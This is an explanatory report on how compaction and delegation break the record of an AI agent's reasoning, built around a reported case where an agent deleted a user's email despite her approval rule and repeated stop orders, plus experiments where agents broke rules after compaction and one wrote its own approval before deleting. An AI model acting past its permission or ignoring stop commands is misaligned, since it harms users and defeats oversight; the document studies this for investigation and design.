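# How context compaction and delegation to sub-agents break the record of an AI agent's reasoning

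## What a record of an agent's reasoning is, and how it can fail

An AI agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, such as an email account or a command line, so that it can carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. As an agent works, it leaves a record of messages, commands, results, and often some text in which the model works out what to do next. When an agent does something unexpected, people read this record to find out why. On long tasks the record can be misleading, because the software around the model regularly replaces older text with a shorter version (compaction) or gives part of the work to another agent (delegation). The reasoning behind a late action may then be in text that the model lost hours earlier or that was never logged. A small, much-discussed case from February 2026 illustrates most of these problems.

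### The inbox case

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions over WhatsApp. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started clearing the inbox anyway.

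In posts on X that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, Yue wrote that the routine had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. Her screenshots, which Willison transcribed, show that between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands. One command included a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. She ended the run by killing the processes on the Mac mini.

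Taken at face value, the later part of the chat, printed most fully in the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, contradicts Yue's explanation. She reminded the agent that she had asked it not to act until she approved, and asked, "do you remember that?" The reply began, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If compaction had removed the instruction, the agent should not have been able to remember it.

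But her question had just restated the rule, so the model had the rule in its context when it wrote the apology, whether or not it had it during the deletions. The instruction may have survived compaction and the agent acted against it, or compaction may have removed it and the model based its confession on the question. The reply would look much the same in either case, so it is almost no evidence of which happened. A question that left the rule out ("what did I tell you before you started?") would have been a better test, though still a weak one, because the agent might have looked up the answer in a stored file.

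Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after orders sent only a minute or two earlier. PC Gamer cites a reply on X saying that "stop" on its own aborts whatever OpenClaw is doing, and that users should repeat it if several tasks are queued. The screenshots show Yue trying variants of the command, but never the word alone. Perhaps her messages waited in a queue while the agent worked through its commands, in which case the model had not received them, but the screenshots can't confirm this.

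Before the incident, Yue had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files. "Maybe I missed something," she wrote in a post quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, adding that she had not yet figured that part out. A leftover instruction could have caused the incident instead of compaction, or along with it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions more generally that a task may fail after compaction even when compaction did not contribute to the failure.

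Even the size of the loss is uncertain. The figure of "hundreds of emails" comes from the agent's apology, which Landymore also quotes in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, a machine-generated entry in an incident monitor, repeats the figure as fact. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) more cautiously says that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real, based on little more than the absence of a plain "stop".

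Yue's account is still the most plausible explanation available. The mechanism is real, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, have since produced unapproved deletions after compaction in a controlled experiment modelled on the case. Their result makes her explanation credible but doesn't show what happened in her run. Showing that would require the summary that replaced the older chat, and the press accounts, which are based on her posts and screenshots, don't include it.

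### How an agent runs, and why it outgrows its context

A language model takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and produces more text. The software around the model, called the scaffold, assembles its input and runs its tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold combines standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to do something, such as print the contents of a file. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the input, and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call. Along the way, the model may also write a reasoning trace (or chain of thought),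 text in which it works towards its next action.

Codex sends the conversation history again with every request, because its designers chose to keep each request self-contained. The model can use only its training and whatever the scaffold includes in the current request. Saying that such an agent "remembers" an instruction therefore means that the instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is in the input, which can be checked.

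The context window limits the length of that input. It is the maximum number of tokens that a model can process in one call and, according to Bolin, it covers the output as well as the input. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single request, and the output of each one stays in the input. In Yue's case, the emails caused the problem, because the contents of every message the agent opened took up space in the same window as her one-line instruction.

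Designers have two main ways around the context limit. In compaction, the scaffold replaces older parts of the context with something shorter, usually a model-written summary, and the run continues. In delegation, the main agent (the orchestrator) assigns parts of the task to sub-agents, each with its own context, and receives only their reports. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that using sub-agents with fresh contexts can spare the main agent from compaction. However, the main agent then makes decisions based on reports about work whose details it has not read.

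Yue's line is a kind of text that seems especially exposed to this. Wang and colleagues call it a side constraint, meaning a user's requirement about how the agent should carry out a task. It stays in force until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. A task still makes sense without its side constraint. If an agent's context contains "clear out this inbox" but not "wait for my approval", the agent still has a complete, workable task, and the remaining text may not show that anything is missing.

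### Text read, text written, text stored

An investigator needs to distinguish three bodies of text that people often group together as "the log" of an agent's run.

A model's effective context is the exact input it read when it chose a particular action, including instructions, tool descriptions, recent messages and any summary of older ones. A premise is a statement in that input, true or false, that the action depended on. The model writes a reasoning trace, messages and tool calls. The stored record is mainly the transcript, which is the saved sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs from the run. Many agents also keep persistent memory, which consists of notes or files that they write outside the context and read again later.

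In a short run, a reader of the transcript sees roughly what the model saw, because the scaffold saves what the model writes and feeds it back at the next step. As a run gets longer, the transcript and what the model saw increasingly differ.

After compaction, OpenClaw still stores text that the model no longer reads. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction*, the full conversation history stays on disk, and compaction changes only what the model sees on the next turn. In Codex, the model can keep using reasoning that the user cannot read. OpenAI's servers return the reasoning as a short readable summary and an encrypted block, which Codex passes back with later requests. Codex's newer form of compaction similarly returns an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Even a complete copy of everything that passed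 through the user's machine would therefore contain, at the point of compaction, a string the user cannot read.

The model may also read text that never passes through the user's machine. Bolin notes that OpenAI's server controls the content of the system message, the part of the input with the highest priority, and sets the order of the first items. A log that records everything passing through the user's machine can therefore still omit part of the effective context.

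A record can also mislead about timing, as in Yue's case. The agent wrote her approval rule into MEMORY.md only after it had deleted her mail and apologized. Tom's Hardware explains that the contents of this file survive compaction, so anyone who opened it the next day would have found a firm rule to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. They could wrongly infer that the model had this rule while it was deleting mail. A stored note is evidence about an action only if one can show that the note existed before the action and that the scaffold had loaded it.

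A file on Yue's Mac mini would settle at least half of her case. OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* describes an append-only transcript on the host machine. It holds the messages, the tool calls and each compaction summary, with a pointer to the first message that the software kept intact. An investigator could check whether the instruction appeared in the last summary before the first deletion, in the messages from that summary's pointer onwards, or in the configuration files as they stood that evening. The documentation is later than the incident, and the version Yue ran may have differed. If the instruction was missing, her account of the loss would be right. The stray "be proactive" line would remain a possible cause, since the absence of a prohibition does not by itself explain why the agent went ahead so energetically.

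Calls for accountability after the incident did not always draw these distinctions. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, demanded an audit of the whole "agent train" to reveal what went wrong and who is responsible. Finding out what went wrong and finding out who is responsible require different records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record of lifecycle events and governance decisions that links data versions, configurations and evaluations to owners and approvals. Such a trail could identify who approved a model for deployment, and under what conditions. Even a perfect trail of this kind could leave the deletion of a given email unexplained, because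 the explanation depends on what was in the model's input at 6:01 that evening.

### Three ways a reason goes missing

*Gone from the context, present in an archive.* The agent acts without an instruction or finding it once had, although the text still exists on disk. According to OpenClaw's documentation, if the request for a summary times out in the middle of a turn and there is no earlier summary to reuse, the software may drop older messages without a new summary. Facts that no summary covered then leave the model's context, and later compactions do not restore them, but the transcript keeps every message. If Yue is right, her case belongs here too.

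This is the most hopeful situation for someone asking why the agent acted, but the archive holds more than the model had in its context at the time. A person who reads the transcript from top to bottom finds a clear order, then a flagrant breach of it, and naturally concludes that the agent disobeyed, even if compaction had removed the order. It is sounder to find the last compaction before the action and work out what the model could have known from that point on. The difference matters for the remedy, because a model that overrides an instruction in its context needs different treatment from a scaffold that loses one. Questioning the agent doesn't replace this work, because it composes its answer from its present context, as the "Yes, I remember" exchange showed.

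*Written but not kept.* The text existed, but no usable copy remains. A scaffold may discard reasoning traces after each step, or routine maintenance may delete an old session; OpenClaw's default cut-off for stale sessions is 30 days. Users' instructions are particularly vulnerable. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* observes that an agent can recover most of what it needs after compaction by rereading the files it was working on, but most instructions that a user adds or changes during a session are saved only in the conversation. If the session record is deleted, there may be no other copy of them.

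Encrypted reasoning is a borderline case of this category. For customers who have opted out of data retention, Bolin writes, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. The customer may therefore hold reasoning she cannot read, and OpenAI, which could decrypt it, has no copy. An investigator in this position can often show that a gap exists, when it begins and who last had the text, but she should not guess what the missing text said. If the surviving messages show no sign that the agent considered asking for approval, that is only weak evidence that the missing ones didn't either.

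The model may act without ever writing down a reason. The comments in the commands that Willison transcribed are about which mail to trash and how long to keep going, and none is about permission. Yue's files may contain a fuller reasoning trace. If they don't, no search will show when the agent weighed her instruction, and it may never have done so.

The same failure can affect the link between a stored note and an action, even when both are on file. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes the current value of a record from its provenance, meaning where it came from. If software saves only the value, an auditor has to guess afterwards which record caused a behaviour. Keeping the files longer does not help, because the link was never recorded. The scaffold has to record it when the agent acts. Otherwise an investigator can only reconstruct the effective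 context as well as the files allow, and perhaps run the model again without the suspect sentence to see whether it still deletes the mail. A changed result would be good evidence that the sentence mattered, but it would not recover a reason that the model never wrote.

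## How compaction replaces an agent's context

To find out what was in a model's input at a late step, an investigator has to work out what each earlier compaction removed and what replaced it. Most scaffolds follow the same basic procedure for compaction, though the details differ.

### One compaction, step by step

The scaffold keeps count of the tokens in the agent's history. Let H be that history, ℓ(H) its length in tokens and L the size of the context window. Compaction starts when

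ℓ(H) ≥ αL

where α is a fraction that the developer sets. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, α is 0.9 by default, according to the institute's *Compaction* page. Other developers use a fixed number of tokens, such as the default of 150,000 in an earlier version of Anthropic's *Compaction* page. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, start compaction when the space left in the window falls below a threshold T, so that L − ℓ(H) < T. With their 64,000-token window and a T of 10,240, this amounts to an α of about 0.84.

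An agent can reach such a threshold quickly. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's developers, uses an agent that reads eight review articles on ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. With the threshold set at 150,000 tokens, the fourth article triggers compaction.

The count can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Context editing* warns that the company's client-side software (which runs on the developer's machine) may add up tokens from several internal calls when an agent uses web search. In its example, the real context may be only 63,000 tokens long, but the software counts 334,400 and compacts far too early. An agent's context may therefore have been compacted even if the visible conversation is short.

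Once the count passes the threshold, the scaffold adds a summarization prompt to the history, and the model writes a summary instead of taking its next action. Prompts vary widely in what they list. Anthropic's earlier default told the model to write down "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc", with no mention of the user's instructions. The prompt in Anthropic's client-side software is fuller and covers the user's constraints, failed approaches, and decisions "and their rationale". Li and colleagues' prompt has nine headings, including one for all user messages. Developers can also write their own prompt, which replaces the default entirely. One of Anthropic's examples is "Focus on preserving code snippets, variable names, and technical decisions." A model given only that prompt would have no instruction to keep a rule like Yue's.

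The scaffold then builds a new context. In Li and colleagues' formula, it consists of the system prompt, the summary inside a fixed template, and the last k turns word for word. A turn is one model response with the tool results that followed it, and k is normally 2. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) also keeps the user's original task prompt and sets k to 1. Anthropic's client-side software replaces the entire message history with the summary.

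These choices determine which instructions reach the next step in the user's own words. In Jiang and colleagues' setup, a rule in the original task would always be kept word for word. A rule that the user added halfway through, as Yue did, would be kept word for word if it was in the last turn. Otherwise, whether it reached the next step would depend on the summary.

Anthropic illustrates the result with an agent that is analysing a directory of files for a report. Compaction replaces a history of more than fifty exchanges and nearly 100,000 tokens with a single message of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. The message records that the agent has analysed 52 files and found three deprecated dependencies, and that the user wants the executive summary first, but it omits the names of the dependencies. This is only an illustration, and the agent could presumably look the names up again, but it shows how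 a summary can keep a conclusion without the observations behind it.

The model uses this new context to choose its next action, and the template around the summary may affect that choice. Jiang and colleagues' template attributes the summary to "another agent" that started the task. Li and colleagues' template tells the model to continue "without asking any further questions", which makes sense on a coding benchmark, where nobody can answer. But if an agent was supposed to wait for its user's approval and the summary left out that rule, the same instruction would further encourage the agent to go ahead.

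### Summaries of summaries

A long run may go through these steps several times. Let S(k) be the summary from the kth compaction, N(k) the history that the agent has added since then, and C the summarizing step. Then

S(k+1) = C(S(k) + N(k))

The model writes each later summary from the previous summary and the recent history, without going back to the original text. Jiang and colleagues state this explicitly for their method. Isabella He also describes Anthropic's compaction as including earlier compaction blocks in the new summary, along with everything else.

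A detail from the first hour therefore has to survive every later compaction. If each compaction independently had a 90% chance of keeping it, its chance of surviving five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real summaries are probably less random, because a line already under a heading is easy to copy into the next summary. But once a detail is lost, the agent can recover it only by coming across it again, for example by rereading a file. The model also can't check an old summary against the text it replaced, so it treats a mistake in S(1) as ordinary history when it writes S(2).

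Inspect is a partial exception because its summary method detects an existing summary and condenses only what came after it. This should keep older text from being rewritten repeatedly, though the context presumably fills up faster.

The recursion also makes investigation harder. The last summary before an action shows what the model had in its context, but an investigator may need every earlier summary, in order, to trace one sentence of it to its source.

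### Shortening a context without a summary

Some methods remove text by a fixed rule. The mildest clears old tool outputs. By default, Anthropic's version starts at 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool uses with their results, and replaces each older result with a placeholder. The context still shows that the agent opened a file, but not what the file contained.

Isabella He calls clearing tool results one of the safest ways to recover space, because the agent can call the tool again if it needs the data. That works for a file that nobody has changed. But the contents of a web page, an inbox or a file that the agent has since edited may be different the second time, and then the new result doesn't show the data the agent used for its earlier decision.

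A scaffold can also clear old reasoning, which Anthropic's software stores in "thinking blocks". If a developer turns on this clearing without changing its settings, it keeps only the current turn's thinking blocks. Anthropic counts turns differently from Li and colleagues. Its turns last until the user's next message, however many tools the agent calls. An agent that works for an hour on one request therefore keeps that hour's reasoning until the user writes again, unless something else removes it first. If the user then asks "why did you delete those emails?", the model answers without the reasoning it wrote while deleting them. When a developer doesn't turn on this option, the default varies by model, and some models keep all their thinking blocks.

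Trimming is even cruder because it drops the oldest messages. Inspect's version keeps all system and input messages and, by default, 80% of conversation messages.

Fixed rules make reconstruction easier, because anyone who has the full history and the settings can reapply the rule and get the context the model had. This doesn't work for a summary, because a model that summarizes the same history twice will usually produce two different texts. Reconstructing the context therefore requires a saved copy of the summary the agent used.

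Scaffolds can combine any of these methods with files outside the context. Inspect and Anthropic's platform can warn the model as the threshold approaches, so that it can write important information to memory files first. Inspect then replaces the saved content in the history with a description of what the model saved. A scaffold can also save the complete history, as OpenClaw does with its transcript. The agent benefits from that file only if it has a tool for reading it and a reason to look, and an agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to look for it.

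| Method | What leaves the context | What stays | Can a person read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by the agent's own model | Older messages, reasoning and tool results | The summary; in some scaffolds also the original task and the last few turns | Yes |
| Clearing tool outputs | Older tool results, and optionally the calls | Messages, recent tool results, and placeholders for the old ones | Yes |
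| Clearing reasoning | Reasoning from older turns | Messages, tool calls and tool results | Yes, except for any encrypted reasoning that remains |
| Trimming | The oldest messages | System messages, input messages and recent conversation | Yes |
| Saving the full history to a file | Nothing, until the scaffold applies another method | Whatever the other method leaves; the file itself is outside the context | Yes, including the file if its contents are unencrypted |
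| OpenAI's compaction | Earlier items, except any that the server retains | An encrypted compaction item and any retained items | The retained messages, but not the compaction item |
| Anthropic's server-side compaction | Older turns | A summary, and recent turns if the developer keeps them | Yes, except for encrypted reasoning in the recent turns |

### OpenAI's encrypted item and Anthropic's readable summary

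OpenAI and Anthropic both offer to run compaction on their own servers, but they return different things.

With OpenAI's automatic version, the developer sets a token threshold. When a conversation crosses it, the server runs a compaction pass, sends an encrypted compaction item in the response already under way, prunes the context, and lets the model continue. The context can therefore change partway through a response. In its current guide, OpenAI says the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

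OpenAI doesn't explain what form the item's contents take, and users can't check because the item is encrypted. The guide mentions in passing that the model produces "the summary", which suggests ordinary text, but Bolin's phrase "latent understanding" might suggest something else.

The item can also affect which tools the model can use. If a developer adds a tool during the conversation, automatic compaction stores its description inside the encrypted item. The model can still call the tool afterwards, even if no readable part of the shortened context mentions it. Compaction that the developer triggers manually doesn't preserve these tools, so the developer has to supply them again.

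OpenAI also has a separate function that takes a full context and returns a shorter one. The result may include some of the original items alongside an encrypted item, so parts of it may still be readable. For automatic compaction, OpenAI tells developers they can drop everything before the latest compaction item to make requests faster. A developer who does this and keeps no other copy has only an encrypted string in place of the earlier history.

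Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes replacing the context with a summary that the company's model, Claude, writes on the server. The earlier version of the documentation describes a compaction block that contains this summary, and the current overview doesn't describe the block as encrypted. In threshold compaction, the developer can make the server pause once the summary is ready, and a program could then check it for the user's standing instructions and add any missing ones word for word. A developer who uses OpenAI's item can still repeat instructions after it, but can't first check what the item left out.

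Anthropic's newer version lets the developer request a summary at any time, including in the background while the agent keeps working. The summary covers the conversation up to the request but takes effect only when the developer swaps it in. An investigator needs the time of the swap rather than the request, because the model works from the original text until then.

If a compaction item is unreadable, an investigator can only question the model. Isabella He's tutorial includes probe questions that test which facts survive compaction, and an investigator could put similar questions to a model that has the encrypted item in its context. As in Yue's case, a correct answer is evidence that a fact survived only if the model couldn't have got it from the question or a file. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the fact was lost, since models sometimes fail to use information in their context.

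Anthropic's summaries are readable, but part of the context may not be. Anthropic explains on a support page that thinking blocks are encrypted, so a person who inspects a transcript can't read their contents. An example in Anthropic's *preserved thinking* documentation shows such a block, with an empty text field and a long signature. If a developer keeps recent turns word for word, those turns may include reasoning that the model can use but the developer can't read. Older reasoning may be easier to study, because whatever the model included in its summary is in plain text.

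### The providers' case for compaction

Providers argue that compaction is useful even before a long run reaches the context limit. Isabella He cites studies of "context rot", the tendency of models to recall information less accurately as the context grows. On this view, a summary should be compared with a very long input that the model uses badly and that costs more to process, rather than with perfect recall of everything that came before.

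Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, an announcement from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that clearing old tool calls and results improved performance on a set of complex search tasks by 29% over the baseline. Adding a memory tool raised the improvement to 39%. In a 100-turn web search evaluation, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context.

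Anthropic describes the search tasks as an internal evaluation set, and it has an interest in the result because it sells the feature. The announcement doesn't give the baseline score, the number of tasks or the variation between runs, so outsiders can't judge how large or reliable the 29% gain is. The figure also measures the effect of clearing tool results, so it isn't evidence about summaries.

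Academic comparisons have had mixed results. Li and colleagues tested GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs and automated tests check the fixes. The model did about as well with compaction as without it, solving 59.8% of the tasks with an 80,000-token window and up to three compactions, and 59.5% with a 160,000-token window and no compaction.

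Jiang and colleagues found that a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, performed clearly worse with compaction. With a 128,000-token window and no compaction, it scored 49.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 49.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching through documents. With a 32,000-token window and compaction, it scored 45.8% and 40.7%. It isn't clear how much of the difference between the two studies comes from the model and how much from the smaller window.

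All of these numbers measure whether the agent finished the task. Anthropic lists tasks that need precise recall of early details or exact state across many variables as less suitable for client-side compaction. A user's instruction from the start of a session is one such detail.

### Training a model to write summaries

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train models to write better summaries. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

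To test how much the summary matters, Li and colleagues first kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the working agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved 49.0% of their 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the weakest summarizer, 50.5% with its own summaries and 55.5% with the best summarizer. The best and worst results differ by 6.5 percentage points, or 13 tasks, even though the agent compacted only about once per task. Li and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs in this comparison, so the 1.5-point gap between the two lower scores may be noise.

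The CompactionRL training method rewards an agent only for completing the task correctly, and applies this reward to its summaries as well as its other outputs. The researchers did not reward summary quality separately because they thought hand-designed measures might miss details that are useful for continuing the task.

Compaction splits a run into segments, and the credit for the outcome has to be divided among them during training. Placing the final reward at the end of every segment would treat an early summary as if it had led directly to success. Li and colleagues instead multiply each segment's credit by (γλ)^N, where N is the number of tokens the model writes in later segments and γλ is a discount factor slightly below one. Early summaries therefore receive a weaker signal than late ones. GLM-4.5-Air scored 66.4% after training with this discount and 63.0% without it.

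With the full method, GLM-4.5-Air improved from 59.8% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. When the researchers trained the agent with compaction but did not train the summaries, it still reached 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified, so better summaries explain only part of that gain. On Terminal-Bench it reached only 21.7%, so training the summaries accounted for nearly all the gain there. The method has since been used to train GLM-5.2, a much larger open model.

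The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 tasks from 0 to 5. The average score was 3.30 for a model trained without compaction and 3.52 for the CompactionRL model, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.02 to 0.42. The score for accuracy about the task's requirements was 0.33 higher for the CompactionRL model. The score for recording failures, diagnoses and rejected approaches, the closest of the five criteria to a record of reasons, was only 0.10 higher. Without error bars for the separate criteria, this gap is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect from the reward.

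Suppose an agent has found that version 2.2 of a library breaks the login page. One summary might read "use version 2.1", and another "use version 2.1, because 2.2 breaks the login page". If both lead to the same working program, they receive the same reward. Including the reason increases the reward only if it changes a later action in a way that improves the final score, for instance by stopping the agent from upgrading the library. A false reason would receive the same reward as a true one if the program still passed its tests.

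Training for task success doesn't necessarily remove reasons. Li and colleagues' summaries became longer and more detailed during training, and a record of failed attempts often helps an agent avoid repeating them. But the training gives the agent no incentive to keep an explanation that only a later human reader would need.

Jiang and colleagues wanted a more direct signal, because a task's final result depends on many steps after any one summary. Their method, RECAP, adds a reward for preserving behaviour. After a compaction, the agent continues from the shortened context h̃. The training procedure then takes the text the agent wrote and calculates how likely the same model would have been to write each token if it still had the original context h. The difference is called the behaviour distortion:

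D = Σ KL( π(· | h̃, s) ‖ π(· | h, s) )

Here π is the model's probability distribution over the next token, s is the text since the compaction, and the sum runs over the tokens the agent writes before the next compaction or the end of the task. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A summary gets a higher reward when D is small. The same comparison also trains the agent's later actions to resemble those it would have taken with the full history.

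RECAP raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 58.2% to 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with training on task success alone. The SWE-bench gain depended on how heavily the researchers weighted the new reward. They chose the weight on separate validation tasks, but two of the four weights they tried would have left the score slightly below the 46.8% baseline.

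The reward for summaries also had little effect by itself, lowering the BrowseComp-Plus score by 1.5 points and raising the SWE-bench score by 1.1. Training only the later actions raised the BrowseComp-Plus score to 60.3%, while the average summary, the agent's account of its work, shrank to less than half its previous length.

In principle, RECAP's reward could protect a side constraint better than a reward for task success would. If the model would have waited for approval with the full history but starts deleting after compaction, its action distributions in the two cases differ sharply at that point, which lowers the summary's reward. The summary still gets no reward for keeping a reason that doesn't affect the next actions. The protection also weakens over repeated compactions, because the second summary is compared with a context that already contains the first. If the first summary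 dropped the rule, the second isn't penalized for omitting it.

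## What compaction summaries leave out

Researchers who study these losses check whether the summary includes a rule from before compaction and whether the agent breaks that rule afterwards. An investigator needs both checks, because an agent can follow a rule that the summary omits or break one that it includes.

### The inbox case as an experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a controlled version of Yue's case in *Lost in Compaction*. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens), mostly from a public archive of Enron mail. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, tools for listing, reading, deleting and sending mail. They prompted the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The software did not block deletions, so this instruction was the only safeguard. Scripted replies such as "Keep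 going" kept the agent working without approving a deletion. The scaffold compacted the context once, when it passed 100,000 tokens.

The researchers saved 20 runs at the point of compaction and continued each one five times, with a different wording of "keep going" each time. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted mail in 30 of the 100 continuations. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

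The summary had lost the instruction in 28 of the 30 sessions where the agent deleted mail, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because 75 of all 100 summaries had lost it. The agent deleted mail in 37% of the sessions without the instruction (28 of 75) and 8% of the sessions with it (2 of 25). Losing the instruction was associated with a much higher risk of deletion, yet the agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions without it.

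The 100 sessions are not independent, because each summary was used in five of them. The comparison is therefore between 15 summaries that lost the instruction and 5 that kept it, and the 28 sessions with deletions could have come from as few as six summaries. The finding of no deletions before compaction also rests on just 20 histories. If the true rate of early deletions were 14%, a sample of 20 would still contain none about one time in twenty.

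The summaries that kept the instruction may also have differed in other ways, for example by describing the job more clearly as making suggestions. The agent was also further into the task after compaction and may have been more ready to act. To address both problems, the researchers repeated all 100 continuations from the same summaries and mailboxes, but appended the instruction to the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

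This is the experiment's best evidence that the missing instruction mattered, because nothing else changed. But 13 sessions still went wrong even though the rule had just been restated. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran a simpler and more decisive test. Chen gave seven models workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then harmless work, then a request for something the rules prohibited. With the rules in the full context, no model broke them. After one compaction, the models broke them in 30% of episodes. For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summaries. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen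 put the rule back into the same summary.

Restoring the rule probably worked better in Chen's episodes because each ended with a single tool call, whereas the inbox agent worked through hundreds of emails and had many chances to break the rule.

Chen also swapped summaries between models. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each condition had only 15 runs, but the gap is large. A model may seem to follow rules well on long tasks mainly because it writes good summaries.

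Omitting a rule also does the most harm when the rule forbids something the model would otherwise do. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models tend to follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

### How often a constraint reaches the summary

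The inbox experiment used a single constraint. To test others, Wang and colleagues built CONPACT, a benchmark that inserts a side constraint into a long history, compacts the history and checks the result. They wrote 15 constraints of five kinds, covering what the agent may do, what information it may use or reveal, how it should work, which acceptable options it should prefer, and how its replies should look. One example is "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder."

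The histories, each about 100,000 tokens long, came from public conversations with ChatGPT (WildChat), tool-using agent runs (Hermes Agent) and long web-research runs (OpenResearcher). Few ordinary conversations reach that length, so the researchers joined shorter ones on similar topics. WildChat histories contained an average of 128 conversations and Hermes histories an average of seven, while the OpenResearcher runs were long enough on their own. Combining 50 histories from each source with 15 constraints gave 750 tests per source for most compactors.

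In the standard test, the constraint appeared once, in the first user message. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the compacted text still included it. A human annotator who checked 50 cases blind agreed with GPT-5.4 on all of them.

On average, 17% of the constraints survived. This is a plain average over eight compactor settings and three sources, and results varied widely between settings. Six of the settings averaged about 6%. Two of those six don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns, so it was almost certain to lose a constraint from the first message, and the other deletes individual tokens. The remaining two settings, both using GPT-5.4-mini, averaged about 50%, although the researchers tested them on longer histories and with fewer trials.

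Even the same model and prompt gave very different results on different histories. With OpenClaw's summarization prompt, which has a heading for constraints and preferences, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98.0% of constraints on OpenResearcher, 88.4% on Hermes and 6.7% on WildChat. The 17% figure therefore depends heavily on which compactors and histories the researchers chose, and an investigator could not apply it to a particular run as a general survival rate.

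The summaries were also short. With the Anthropic prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 672 tokens for a 10,000-token Hermes history and 857 tokens for a 100,000-token one. The summary in Anthropic's illustration was at least twice as long. Longer summaries might have kept more. When Chen cut the summary budget from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

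Constraints from late in a session survived more often than early ones. When gpt-oss-120b summarized Hermes histories with OpenClaw's prompt, it kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Wang and colleagues think this is because the summarization prompt comes right after the history, so late constraints are closest to it. In a follow-up test that fits this explanation, halving the history raised survival to 59% for constraints at the beginning but barely changed it for those at the end.

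Users can make a constraint a little more likely to survive compaction. Introducing it with "This is an important constraint" raised survival from 9.1% to 22.0% in one Hermes comparison. Repeating the constraint also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions, far more than most users would tolerate.

### When a lost constraint changes behaviour

To measure the effect on behaviour, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a new request after compaction and asked it to choose between two responses, one of which complied with the constraint. A model can choose the compliant response without knowing the constraint, so they corrected for this with a measure called effective retention:

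ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

Here c_comp is the share of compliant choices after compaction, and c_full is the share with a full history that never contained the constraint. The upper bound, c_ub, is the share when the researchers add the constraint after the summary, immediately before the request. An ER of 1 means compaction preserved all of the constraint's effect on behaviour, and an ER of 0 means it preserved none.

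For gpt-oss-120b's own summaries of Hermes histories, written with OpenClaw's prompt, the three shares were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%. This gives (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 0.28, the best result among the six settings for which the researchers could calculate the measure.

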